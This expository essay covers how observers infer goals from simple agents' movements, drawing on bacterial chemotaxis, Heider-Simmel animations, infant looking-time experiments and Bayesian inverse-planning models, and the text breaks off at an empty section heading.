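# Inferring Goals from Behaviour: Internal States and Environmental Outcomes in Simple Agents

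## Goals, internal states and outcomes: the question and its terms

Goal attribution is the judgment that an agent's behaviour has a particular end, for example that a person is reaching for a cup or that a worm is heading for damp soil. People make such judgments even about very simple agents. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell crawls after a zigzagging bacterium and engulfs it, and he finds it almost impossible to watch without seeing a predator and its prey. Psychologists study how observers arrive at these judgments, biologists study the organisms themselves, and philosophers ask what would make such a judgment true. Single cells are useful for examining the philosophers' question because a cell contains so little that could be a goal.

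Biologists understand *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, in unusual detail. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes how it swims. In uniform water it travels roughly straight for about a second (a run), thrashes more or less on the spot for about a tenth of a second (a tumble), then sets off again in a fairly random direction. When an attractant, a chemical that draws cells, is more concentrated in one direction, runs up the gradient last longer while runs down it keep their usual length, so the cell drifts towards higher concentrations. Chemotaxis is movement up or down a chemical gradient.

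An observer can describe that drift in at least three ways. The first is that the bacterium is seeking food. The second is that it is keeping an internal signal steady. This signal, which Berg half-jokingly calls "happiness", sets how likely the cell is to tumble, and it sits at a baseline unless the concentration has changed within the last four seconds or so. The third is that the bacterium is just responding to a chemical. Attractant molecules bind to receptors, the flagella turn one way for longer, and the description needs nothing more.

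All three descriptions fit the cell's track, but changing the water can make some fit better than others. Jennings (1906), in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, reports an experiment by the botanist Pfeffer on bacteria that gather in weak potassium chloride. One of his species feeds on rotting plants, which leak potassium salts, so the salt normally keeps it near its food. When Pfeffer added a little mercuric chloride, a poison, the bacteria still swam in and died at once. This fits the third description best, but it hardly refutes the first, since someone who drinks poisoned wine may still have been thirsty.

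### The terms

An observer is anyone or anything that watches an agent's behaviour and describes it, such as an adult, an infant or an algorithm. An environmental outcome is a state of the world outside the agent that its behaviour tends to bring about, such as the agent being near food. An internal state is any condition inside the agent that affects what it does next.

A goal is the outcome that some behaviour is *for*. Most behaviour has many more outcomes than goals. In his lecture notes *The Teleological Stance*, Butterfill gives the example of someone pouring tea into a mug, who also moves an elbow and displaces some air. He also distinguishes the goal, which is an outcome and not a mental state, from a representation of that outcome, which he calls a goal-state. Some ants build traps from plant hair and fungus, then sting, carry off and carve up the large insects they catch. Catching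 insects is the goal of the trap-building, whether or not any ant intends it.

In reactive behaviour, the stimulus and the agent's wiring determine what happens, whatever the behaviour achieves. Purposive behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about an outcome. The distinction depends on what "because" means. Ancestors of *E. coli* that climbed gradients presumably left more descendants, so in one sense today's cells climb because climbing brings food. The biologist Ernst Mayr attributed goal-directedness to an evolved program of this sort. Ball objects that a program defined so broadly adds nothing to the statement that organisms have goals and means of pursuing them. Moreover, evolution explains why the wiring exists, but a cell with very useful wiring could still be purely reactive.

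### Three senses of "internal state"

Someone who says that a simple agent's goal is "really" an internal state could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

One is a motivational state, an internal state such as hunger that determines which of several goals the agent pursues. Jennings collected many cases. A well-fed sea anemone stays where it is, while a starved one creeps off to explore and accepts things the fed one ignores or rejects. His clearest example is *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled swimmer containing green bodies that make oxygen in the light. When the water holds plenty of oxygen, the animal readily swims into a dark region. When the oxygen has nearly run out, it turns back at the edge of the dark. The boundary between light and dark is the same both times, so the difference in behaviour must come from a difference within the animal.

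A controlled variable is a quantity that an agent's activity keeps near a particular value, the reference value, despite disturbances. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a chapter first published in 1945, gives the example of the number of red cells in a mammal's blood. After severe bleeding, the bone marrow makes new cells until the count returns to normal. If a mammal with a full supply receives a transfusion, its body destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly puts the same amount of blood back, neither process starts. The red-cell count is the quantity that the body's activity keeps steady, whereas hunger determines which goal an animal pursues.

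The bacterium's internal signal, its "happiness", keeps returning to its baseline, as a controlled variable would. Chemistry inside the cell restores the signal whether or not the cell gets closer to food. Berg measured this return in cells that were stuck to glass by a single flagellum and could turn but not swim. The return to baseline is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the bacterium swims in order to keep the signal steady.

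Finally, "internal state" can mean a representation of the outcome, which is Butterfill's goal-state. A person who walks to the kitchen for a biscuit has a biscuit in mind before seeing one. The bacterium has a short memory, because its tumbling depends on how the concentration over the last second compares with that over the three seconds before. This memory carries information about where the cell has been, and it is hard to see what in it would represent the food ahead.

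### Loeb and Jennings

The modern dispute took shape around 1900, between people who mostly agreed that citing an animal's purposes explained nothing. The physiologist Jacques Loeb held that animals move as they do because outside forces turn them. He called these forced turns tropisms, the botanists' word for the bending of plants. *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) sets out the theory thirty years after he first proposed it.

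Loeb's explanation starts from the symmetry of the animal's body. When a lamp is to the left of an insect of a kind that approaches light, the left eye gets more light, so chemical reactions run faster there and the muscles connected with that eye tighten. The next impulse to walk reaches unequally tense muscles, and the insect veers towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, both eyes get equal light, the tensions even out and it walks straight ahead. Loeb's favourite evidence was that certain insects move in circles permanently if an experimenter blackens one eye. He wrote that a layman sees will and purpose in an approach to a lamp, whereas "in reality the animal is forced to go where carried by its legs".

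The zoologist Herbert Jennings had meanwhile been watching single cells whose behaviour did not fit Loeb's scheme. He describes how *Spirillum*, a corkscrew-shaped bacterium, gathers round an air bubble in water that is running out of oxygen. The bacteria swim in all directions, and one that happens to enter the oxygen-rich zone crosses it without changing course. It reverses only when it is about to leave on the far side. It goes back and forth like this, and the zone gradually fills with bacteria that entered by chance and have not left. On Loeb's scheme, the oxygen should instead have turned each cell by acting more strongly on the side nearest the bubble.

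The physiologist Engelmann had reported an observation that was even harder to explain. He studied a purple bacterium that needs light and collects in lit areas. When he dimmed the whole field by closing the microscope's diaphragm, the bacteria at once shot backwards, often by ten or twenty times their own length. The light had fallen equally on all sides of them, so they were reacting to a change in light over time rather than a difference between their sides.

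Jennings found a more elaborate version of the same pattern in *Paramecium*. It backs away from an obstacle or an irritating chemical, swings its front end round in a circle and tries another direction, repeating this if necessary. He called the method trial, or trial and error. He accepted that some cases fit Loeb's account. A jellyfish escaping harm contracts hardest on the side the stimulus touches, and an electric current produces something like forced movement in *Paramecium*, though Jennings added that the animal never meets such currents in nature.

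Loeb thought lopsided organisms were the wrong place to start. He found "physiological states", Jennings's term for conditions like hunger, too vague to lead to any exact experiment, and as far as he could see, "selection of random movements" could not even be described in terms of physics. He was wrong about this last point. Berg, a physicist, describes the path of *E. coli* as a random walk with measured distributions of run and tumble times, and uses the concentrations of the past few seconds to calculate the internal state that biases the walk. The kind of measurement Loeb had asked for confirmed that Jennings had the better account of how bacteria move.

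Jennings denied that we need to posit any purpose or idea in the mind of a bacterium. In his account, interference with the cell's metabolism makes the cell keep changing what it does until the interference stops. Yet "error" implies a standard, and for Jennings the organism's own metabolism supplies it. Engelmann's purple bacteria gave him a good argument. When placed in a spectrum, they collect in the bands that best drive their metabolism, although in nature they never meet light split into bands and so can't have evolved a preference for particular ones. Pfeffer's poisoned bacteria count against his account, because mercuric chloride severely disrupts metabolism but did not turn them back. Perhaps it killed them too fast, but more likely they were reacting to a sign that usually goes with good conditions and was misleading here.

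### Kinesis and taxis

Later biologists adopted terms that covered both Loeb's and Jennings's animals. In a taxis, a stimulus sets the direction of movement, as the lamp does for Loeb's insect. In a kinesis, the stimulus changes only the rate of moving or turning. Several writers were already using "kinesis" for reactions without orientation when Jennings wrote, and Fraenkel and Gunn made the pair of terms standard in *The orientation of animals*. Kinesis is further divided into orthokinesis, in which the stimulus changes speed, and klinokinesis, in which it changes how often the agent turns. The review *Artificial chemotaxis in micro/nanomotors* (2026) gives *E. coli* as its example of klinokinesis, because the cell adjusts its tumbling without pointing its body up the gradient.

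In 1974, Berg and Brown used an enzyme to generate an attractant evenly throughout the water, so that its concentration rose over time but was the same everywhere. An animal that steers would have had no difference in concentration to steer by, but the bacteria's runs all got longer, whichever way the cells were heading.

Bacterial "chemotaxis" is strictly closer to kinesis than to taxis. In plain kinesis, a cell's tumbling would depend only on the local concentration, so at any given spot it would tumble at the same rate whether it was moving up or down the gradient. *E. coli* responds to changes in concentration, which in a gradient depend on the direction it is moving. *Pseudo-chemotaxis of active Brownian particles competing for food* (2020) calls this klinokinesis with adaptation.

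Usage remains divided. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (2013), "chemokinesis" would be the more accurate word for this biased random walk, whereas *Migration and accumulation of bacteria with chemotaxis and chemokinesis* (2021) calls it "chemotaxis". "Chemotaxis" originally referred to an outcome, the directed movement of bacteria towards or away from a chemical, whatever the mechanism. "Kinesis" refers to the movements that produce the outcome. A population of *E. coli* moves up the gradient, although no single cell steers up it.

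The mechanism also limits which goals one can sensibly attribute to the bacterium. Cheng's *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* (2022) contrasts an ant returning to one particular place, its nest, with an organism moving along a gradient, for which any better place will do. If the bacterium has a goal at all, its behaviour fits the goal of being somewhere better than it was a few seconds ago much more closely than the goal of reaching the top of the gradient.

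### Three questions

Observers can find it compelling, and even useful, to attribute a goal to a moving agent before anyone has settled whether the attribution is true. Berg reports that simulated bacterial tracks give the impression of a bloodhound searching for a scent, finding it and chasing after it. The simulation used random numbers and a rule for lengthening runs. Jennings was sure that if an *Amoeba* were a large animal, people would credit it with hunger and desire just as they credit a dog, and that if it were the size of a whale, doing so might save their lives.

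The goal that an observer attributes to an agent might correspond to a motivational state, a controlled variable or a representation in the agent. It might also correspond to nothing in particular if, as on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, attributing goals is justified by how well it predicts behaviour.

Researchers have proposed different tests for whether behaviour is purposive. In some, the observer checks whether the agent corrects its path by feedback, as a 1943 definition requires, or gets back on course after a push. In others, the observer changes what the movement achieves and checks whether the agent keeps making it. *Spirillum* at the air bubble does well on the first kind of test, since it turns back every time it is about to leave the oxygen. A separate experiment would be needed to find out whether it would stop turning back if doing so no longer kept it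 in the oxygen.

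## What makes observers see a goal in a moving shape

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's outline opens and shuts like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cut-outs a short distance between exposures on a lit glass plate. They told the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 viewers told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arranges to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

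Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the movements as the actions of people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the "house" for protection or out of fear.

Heider and Simmel then looked for what in the film produced this agreement. When the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. When the film runs backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one. Viewers always saw the shapes moving the door, never the reverse, probably because the shapes also move on their own and the door doesn't. Two shapes travelling in file without touching are more ambiguous, since the one behind could be chasing or the one in front could be leading. Heider and Simmel compared this to seeing two animals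 run through high grass. If a dog is behind a rabbit, people see a chase, but if a small rabbit is behind a big one, they see the small one following.

The goal that viewers attributed to a movement also depended on what came before and after it. Of the 14 people in the first group who gave a cause for the disc's entering the house, 11 said it was hiding or running for shelter. All nine who gave a cause for the large triangle's entering said it was going in after the disc. The two movements are much alike, but the first happens during a fight and the second just before a chase.

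This film can't show which features of motion are responsible, because too many of them vary together and its makers evidently had a drama in mind. Researchers nonetheless used it for decades. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* replaced it with 32 new colour animations, which 66 people watched, but these were also designed to depict social plots. Isolating a single cue requires a much simpler film.

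### One dot, one turn

In 2000, the psychologists Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reduced the display to one small object crossing an empty field. Halfway across, it changed speed and direction at the same instant. They told viewers it was a particle under a microscope and asked them to rate how alive it looked from 1 to 7. Ratings rose with the size of the speed change and with the angle of the turn.

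*Motion context and animacy* replicates this result and reports an experiment in which a stationary rectangle shared the screen with the dot. When the dot turned just as it reached the rectangle, viewers tended not to see the turn as intentional or animate. This held whether or not the dot left at the angle that Newtonian mechanics predicts for a bounce. Apparently viewers needed only a possible cause outside the dot, even if the resulting motion was physically incorrect.

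In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) varied the position of a stationary dot relative to a moving dot's path. They found that surroundings could make the moving dot look more alive or less alive, and that this impression correlated with the impression that it was acting intentionally. They concluded that seeing something as alive involves, and may even require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity. The correlation alone doesn't establish that requirement, since people might first see life and then infer intention. A swerving dot can also look alive without seeming to pursue a particular goal, so the single-dot experiments explain animacy better than they explain goal attribution.

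### Chasing

An experimenter can program a chase, which has a definite goal, and then score viewers' answers as right or wrong. In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed viewers a crowd of identical discs and asked them to detect whether one, the "wolf", was pursuing another, the "sheep".

The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the straight line to the sheep. With no deviation, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. With a maximum deviation of 30 degrees, it can head anywhere within a 60-degree wedge centred on the sheep. Viewers readily detected the chase when the wedge was narrow and did worse as it widened, until they could no longer tell a chase from ordinary milling about. In another task, participants steered the sheep and tried not to get caught. They did worst at intermediate deviations, where the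 wolf was too erratic to spot but still direct enough to close in.

Observers can therefore miss a real pursuit. Pursuit by *E. coli* would be very hard to spot by this standard. If Berg's simulated tracks looked like a bloodhound's, that was presumably because of the drift over many runs rather than the heading of any single run.

Directness is a simple motion cue, but in open space it is also the most efficient way to reach something. We therefore cannot tell from chasing displays of this kind whether observers respond to the cue itself or assume that agents act efficiently. The two explanations can be distinguished when an obstacle is in the way, because the most efficient path is then no longer direct.

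### Detours

Infants can't rate a dot from 1 to 7, so psychologists measure how long infants look at an event. They repeat the event until the infant loses interest, which they call habituation, and then change something. If the infant then looks longer, they treat this as a sign that the infant did not expect the change.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with a computer-animated circle in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the design in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. One group of infants watched the circle "jump" over an obstacle to reach another object. The obstacle's size changed from trial to trial, and the height of the jump changed to suit it. A second group watched the circle make the same curved jump to the object with no obstacle in its path. Both groups then saw two new events with the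 obstacle out of the way. In one, the circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the object.

The straight path was the new movement, so infants who had merely learned how the circle moves should have looked longer at it. The first group instead looked longer at the old jump, as if they had expected the circle to take the shorter path once it could. The second group looked equally long at both events. Both groups had become used to the same curved movement but differed in whether the jump had been necessary, so a cue in the movement alone cannot explain the different results.

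*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports the same core result thirty years later, in a similar test with a different display. The 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when an agent took an unnecessary detour to its object than when it went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning that the data were that many times as probable if infants look longer at the detour as under the rival hypothesis.

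A simpler explanation of the 1995 result is that the first group had learned that jumps go with obstacles and noticed when the obstacle was missing. But learning that pairing would not explain infants' other judgments of efficiency. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely cite evidence that infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient than one with more, and that they do not count a short route as better if it requires squeezing through a narrow gap.

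Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, found that one-year-olds who had watched one ball chase another expected the chase to end in a catch, even though they had not seen one. The sample was small, with 20 infants in the chasing condition and 23 in a control without a chase. The experimenters discarded the data of 17 others, mostly for fussiness.

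Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether infants learn about efficiency from their own reaching by studying three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up. The infants watched a person reach over a barrier, or make the same arching reach with no barrier. They looked longer at the inefficient reach if the person's touch changed the object. This preference disappeared if the hand stopped just short and the object changed after a brief delay. The infants also showed no clear preference when the person merely picked the object up. So some expectation of efficiency appears before infants can reach for things themselves, but only where the action has an obvious effect.

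### Boxes with goals

Some psychologists have argued that infants learn about goals from people and gradually extend the idea to other things. Others think that infants have a specialised system of reasoning that responds to features such as self-propulsion, the ability to start moving without a push. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested these two views against each other in five-month-olds, then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people.

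The infants repeatedly watched a box move by itself to one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions, and the box either took a new path to the same object or followed its old path to the other object. Infants looked longer when it went to the other object, which suggests that they had been tracking what the box approached and not just where it went.

A control supports this reading. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes studies in which a non-human agent approached an object with no alternative present, so its approach gave no sign of a preference. When a second object later appeared, infants looked about equally whichever one the agent approached.

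Tests of this design don't always give such clear results, even with people. In one set of recordings, analysed by seven teams, 30 nine-month-olds watched a hand grasp one of two toys. Their looking depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, regardless of the toy. This result is a reason not to rely heavily on any single looking-time study, including the one with the box.

Self-propulsion matters less than Luo and Baillargeon's title suggests. In a 1999 study by Csibra, Gergely and others, infants attributed a goal to an agent even though they had no evidence of how it had started to move. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reviews later findings and argues that starting to move unaided is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal. Self-propulsion does affect infants' expectations about physical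 events. In *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) found that infants of five to six and a half months were surprised when an inert box spontaneously reversed direction but not when a self-propelled one did. Infants can apparently see a box as self-propelled without attributing a goal to it.

A better cue is variation in how the agent reaches the same outcome. Earlier work had suggested that infants of about six months attribute goals only to humans and human-like creatures. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) showed infants a box that varied its approach slightly from trial to trial but always took an efficient route. The infants attributed a goal to the box, and Csibra concluded that variability was the most important behavioural cue. *The early origins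 of goal attribution in infancy* also explains earlier failures with unfamiliar actions by the absence of varied means to the same end and of a salient effect at the end.

Variation helps because it separates the outcome from the movement. A box that always takes one path to one place might just be following that path, but if it takes several paths to the same place, its behaviour is simpler to describe by where it ends up. Not every kind of variation would do this, and Csibra's box varied only within the range of efficient actions.

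### The teleological stance

Gergely and Csibra call the reasoning behind these results the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance assumes that agents bring about outcomes by the most efficient means that the physical constraints of the situation allow. If the circle jumps and ends up beside an object, the observer treats the jump as a means of getting there if and only if something, such as a barrier, justified jumping.

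An observer who knows any two of the three elements can work out the third. An infant can use the outcome and the constraints to predict what the agent will do when a barrier disappears. The infant can also use the action and the constraints to infer the agent's goal, even if the agent never reaches it. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal, with a screen hiding the ground beneath it, infer that there is a barrier behind the screen.

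An observer can see a goal in a moving shape without attributing mental states to it. The observer needs to consider only where things are and where they would be if the action succeeded. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), illustrate this with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions an outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire.

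Gergely and his colleagues first credited one-year-olds with the intentional stance, as the title of their 1995 paper shows. Taking this stance means treating an agent as having beliefs and desires. By 1998, Gergely and Csibra had partly changed their view, arguing that explanations in terms of mental states develop later, as an extension of a stance that does not refer to mental states.

The detour experiments fit either interpretation, because an agent with true beliefs about where the barrier is will do what the teleological stance predicts. The predictions differ only when the agent is mistaken. Csibra and Gergely accept that evidence of teleological reasoning in infants doesn't show whether the infants also attribute mental states. They suspect that even adults think about others' beliefs and desires only when they have reason to, for example when someone acts on a false belief. An observer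 could therefore attribute a goal to a bacterium in the same sense as to the chicken in the first answer, without assuming that the bacterium wants anything.

To judge efficiency, observers need some idea of what the agent can do, and they often lack it. According to Csibra and Gergely, infants use rough measures such as the length of the path and the number of steps, so they sometimes expect people to make physically impossible movements that would be shorter. Similarly, adults watching *E. coli* will think most of its swimming wasteful if they suppose the cell can steer, but may think it rather efficient if they know that it can only tumble and try again.

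A more serious difficulty is that any movement is perfectly efficient if the goal is to make exactly that movement. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people all over the world watch dance and ritual, where the movements look like inefficient ways to achieve any external goal. They propose that observers then take the movements themselves to be the goal.

Infants also allow for constraints on what a person can do. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment by Gergely and others in which an adult lit up a box by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands were busy holding a blanket around herself, and most of them later used their hands on the box. When her hands had been free, most infants copied the forehead press a week later, as though using her forehead was part of the goal.

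When a shape moves inefficiently, observers may attribute a more elaborate goal to it instead of concluding that it has none. If they could always do this, the assumption that agents act efficiently would not rule out any movement. Observers therefore also need a preference for simpler goals, and Bayesian models of these judgments include this preference explicitly.

An action can also be an efficient way to reach several outcomes, any of which could be its goal. In *Minimal Cues of Possession Transfer Compel Infants to Ascribe the Goal of Giving*, infants watch a blue agent move down a narrow corridor, push one object out of its way and arrive at another. The experimenters kept the agent's movements the same and changed only what the displaced object landed beside. When it landed beside another agent, infants could take the push as giving. When it landed beside an inanimate object, they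 had less reason to see the push as anything more than a side effect of reaching the second object.

Observers can also infer goals from cues other than efficiency. Luo and Baillargeon's box faced no obstacle, but infants could rely on its choice between two objects. Csibra and Gergely allow for this and cite evidence that infants give more weight to efficiency when it conflicts with choice. They also allow that observers may link actions with familiar results, or work out what they would be trying to do if they moved that way themselves. The last method is of little use with a bacterium, because people have no experience of moving with flagella.

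### Seeing a goal or judging that there is one

Heider and Simmel said they were studying perception, but they used the word for any cognitive response to a stimulus, which leaves open whether people see a goal or infer it. Many later psychologists have used the word in a stronger sense, to mean that the visual system produces the impression of a goal quickly, whether or not the viewer believes the shape has one.

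There is good evidence that babies are sensitive to the relevant motion from early on. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) reports that babies a few days old prefer to look at shapes that move by themselves and change speed, a preference that can hardly depend on much experience of agents. But this preference does not show that they see the shapes as having goals, and the experiments on efficiency tested infants months older.

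Ratings of how alive a dot looks are weak evidence for perception, since people can give a rating by thinking it over. Gao and his colleagues designed their search task to avoid this problem. Viewers who know there may be a wolf and are trying to find it still fail once its heading varies enough. Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl reported stronger evidence in *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010). In their displays, dart shapes moved at random while always pointing at a moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc together, and this made viewers worse at detecting a real pursuit in the same display. If the impression were just an opinion about the darts, viewers would have had good reason to ignore it.

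People probably see a chase directly but infer the motive behind it. Heider and Simmel's viewers decided whether a shape was hiding or pursuing by fitting its movement into a story, sometimes using what happened next. The infant studies don't settle whether infants see goals or infer them, because looking times show what an infant expected but not how the infant came to expect it.

### Purpose in undirected motion

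The wolfpack darts are a clear false positive, since only their orientation, not their movement, was related to the disc. When participants controlled the disc, they kept it away from darts that pointed at it.

Heider and Simmel's reversed film is a weaker example because the questions asked viewers what kind of person each shape was, which left them little choice but to describe people. All but two of the 44 viewers in this third group described human actions, including an execution that goes wrong and a man's struggle with Fate. Only the first group, who saw the film running forwards, described people without prompting.

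Viewers still saw goals when the film was played in reverse and no longer supported any particular one, but they agreed less about what the goals were. Almost everyone who watched the forward version said the large triangle was chasing the other two shapes round the house. Of the 42 viewers of the reversed film who followed the instructions, only 13 explicitly described that scene. Four said the small triangle and the disc were chasing the large triangle, and five said the large triangle was leading them, in one case as a landlord showing a house to let.

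In *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), Csibra and Gergely suggest that people readily see goals because doing so helps them learn from each other. They describe watching a friend pour hot coffee from one cup to another, wash the empty cup in cold water, pour the coffee back and wash the other cup. This makes no sense until you notice that the coffee is now cool enough to drink, and then you have learned a useful trick. Other animals learn from each other mainly when the result is something they already want, such as food. Humans use many tools and long chains of preparation whose benefits come much later, so they benefit from looking for a goal even when none is obvious, though this habit sometimes leads them to see one that isn't there.

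Szego (2009) found that people who read only English judged an object moving from left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving at the same speed from right to left.

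## Working back from a path to a goal

An agent plans by working out which steps lead to its goal. In inverse planning, an observer starts with the steps and asks which goal would have made them sensible. Gergely and Csibra described this reasoning in words, and other researchers have turned it into a calculation that gives each possible goal a probability. They can use it to compare the theory with people's judgments in detail, and to prove that some things about an agent's goal will never show in its path, however long they watch.

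### The calculation

Before seeing any movement, the observer lists candidate goals and gives each a probability, called a prior. An observer with no reason to favour any goal makes the priors equal, while one who prefers simple goals gives elaborate goals lower priors.

The observer also needs a model of how an agent with each goal would act. The model lists the states the agent can be in (for a moving shape, its possible positions), the actions open to it in each state and where each action is likely to lead. It also includes rewards for getting what the goal requires and costs for moving. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. If the agent in the model always took the best action, a single wrong step would rule out its real goal for good. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, therefore use a rule that allows mistakes:

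P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action, goal))

The left-hand side is the probability that an agent with this goal takes this action in this state. The vertical bar means "given". Q is the value of the action, the total the agent can expect to gain, after costs, if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible from then on. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the observer calculates the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by their sum.

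The remaining symbol, β (beta), measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost always picks the best action. In between, it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then turns the model round:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

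The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observed path. The last term is the prior, and the term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would have made all the observed movements. The observer calculates the likelihood by multiplying together the probabilities of each step. As before, the observer divides by the sum over all the candidate goals, so a goal that isn't among the candidates gets no probability, however well it fits the path.

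### A walker on a line

Suppose a walker stands on a line, with A some way to its left and B some way to its right. It is trying to reach one of them. At each step it moves towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. (This fits the formula above. If every step costs 1, a wrong step costs 2 more than a right one, because the walker has to undo it. A β of about 0.69 then makes the right step four times as likely as the wrong one.)

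The walker goes right, right, left. If its goal is B, the probability of this path is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If its goal is A, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. With equal priors, the posterior probability of B is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

Each step to the right multiplies the odds on B by four, and each step to the left divides them by four. The last two steps therefore cancel, and the observer is as confident after three steps as after one. Priors matter a lot with so little evidence. If the observer had started by thinking A four times as likely as B, the same path would have made the two goals equally likely.

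The answer of 0.8 also depends on the walker having one of these two goals. If it tossed a coin at every step, the probability of right, right, left would be 0.125. For a walker equally likely to want A or B, the probability is 0.08. So this path is slightly better evidence of random wandering than of a walker seeking A or B, even though B is the better guess if it is seeking one of them.

The order of the steps doesn't affect this calculation, but it might well matter to a person. Someone who saw the walker go right, right, left could reasonably wonder whether it had changed its mind, and the model can't represent such a change.

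### Judging goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared several versions of the calculation with people's judgments. Participants watched a circle move through a maze in which the letters A, B and C marked possible goals. A was always in the top right corner and B in the bottom right, while C could be in any of four places. A wall extending up from the bottom edge blocked the circle's way, but in some mazes it had a gap the circle could go through.

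In the fixed-goal model, as in the walker example, the agent has one goal throughout, and any detour is a mistake. In the changing-goals model, the agent may switch to a different goal after any step. In the subgoal model, the agent may visit one other place on the way to its final goal. The fourth model is a motion heuristic based only on the agent's latest movement, not its earlier path. The inferred goal is whichever one the agent has most recently moved towards.

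The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings in three experiments. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The figures are cross-validated, which guards against favouring a model merely because it has more adjustable settings.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
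|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the "goal now" experiment, the film stopped partway and 16 people rated how likely each letter was to be the circle's goal. The heuristic predicted their ratings almost as well as the best model did, mainly because the two make similar predictions on most paths. Their predictions differ when there is a gap in the wall and the circle goes round the wall anyway, and all of the heuristic's large errors were in mazes with a gap. Once the circle was some way past the wall, its latest movements fitted A and B equally well, so the heuristic's ratings for them were about equal. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a circle heading for B would have used the gap. If the circle then turned towards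 B, participants quickly switched to B, whereas the fixed-goal model's rating was still higher for A.

For the second column, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the agent "had in mind" at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because each assumes a single final goal and so gives the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers varied. However, the question encourages people to think of goals as changing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have had this effect.

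The last experiment tested whether people would infer a stop along the way. Its 23 participants watched up to four journeys to the same visible goal, then judged whether the agent would take a direct route from a new starting point or one through a possible subgoal. They expected the indirect route when earlier journeys had bent towards the same spot for no apparent reason, and more strongly when the detour was long or seen from several starting points. They did not expect it when a wall explained the bend. The infants who watched a circle jump over an obstacle made a similar distinction.

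A long enough list of subgoals will fit any path perfectly, but an elaborate goal starts with a low prior, so it is the better explanation only if its improved fit outweighs that prior. An odd bend that appears once is probably a mistake, but if the agent makes the same bend from four different starting points, it probably has a subgoal there.

These correlations are very high for a psychological model, but they support a fairly narrow conclusion. The researchers told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments they also told them where the aliens might be heading. The results therefore concern how people choose between goals once they assume there is one, and don't address how people decide whether a shape has a goal. The predictions also matched responses averaged over participants, and such averages can look more Bayesian than any individual's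 reasoning.

A different model matched people best in the last experiment, which is also awkward. Baker and colleagues suggest that people first work out which type of goal best explains everything they have seen. They calculated how probable each experiment's full set of paths was under each model, and the model that made the paths most probable was always the one that matched people best. The explanation is sensible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

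### Towards one thing or away from another

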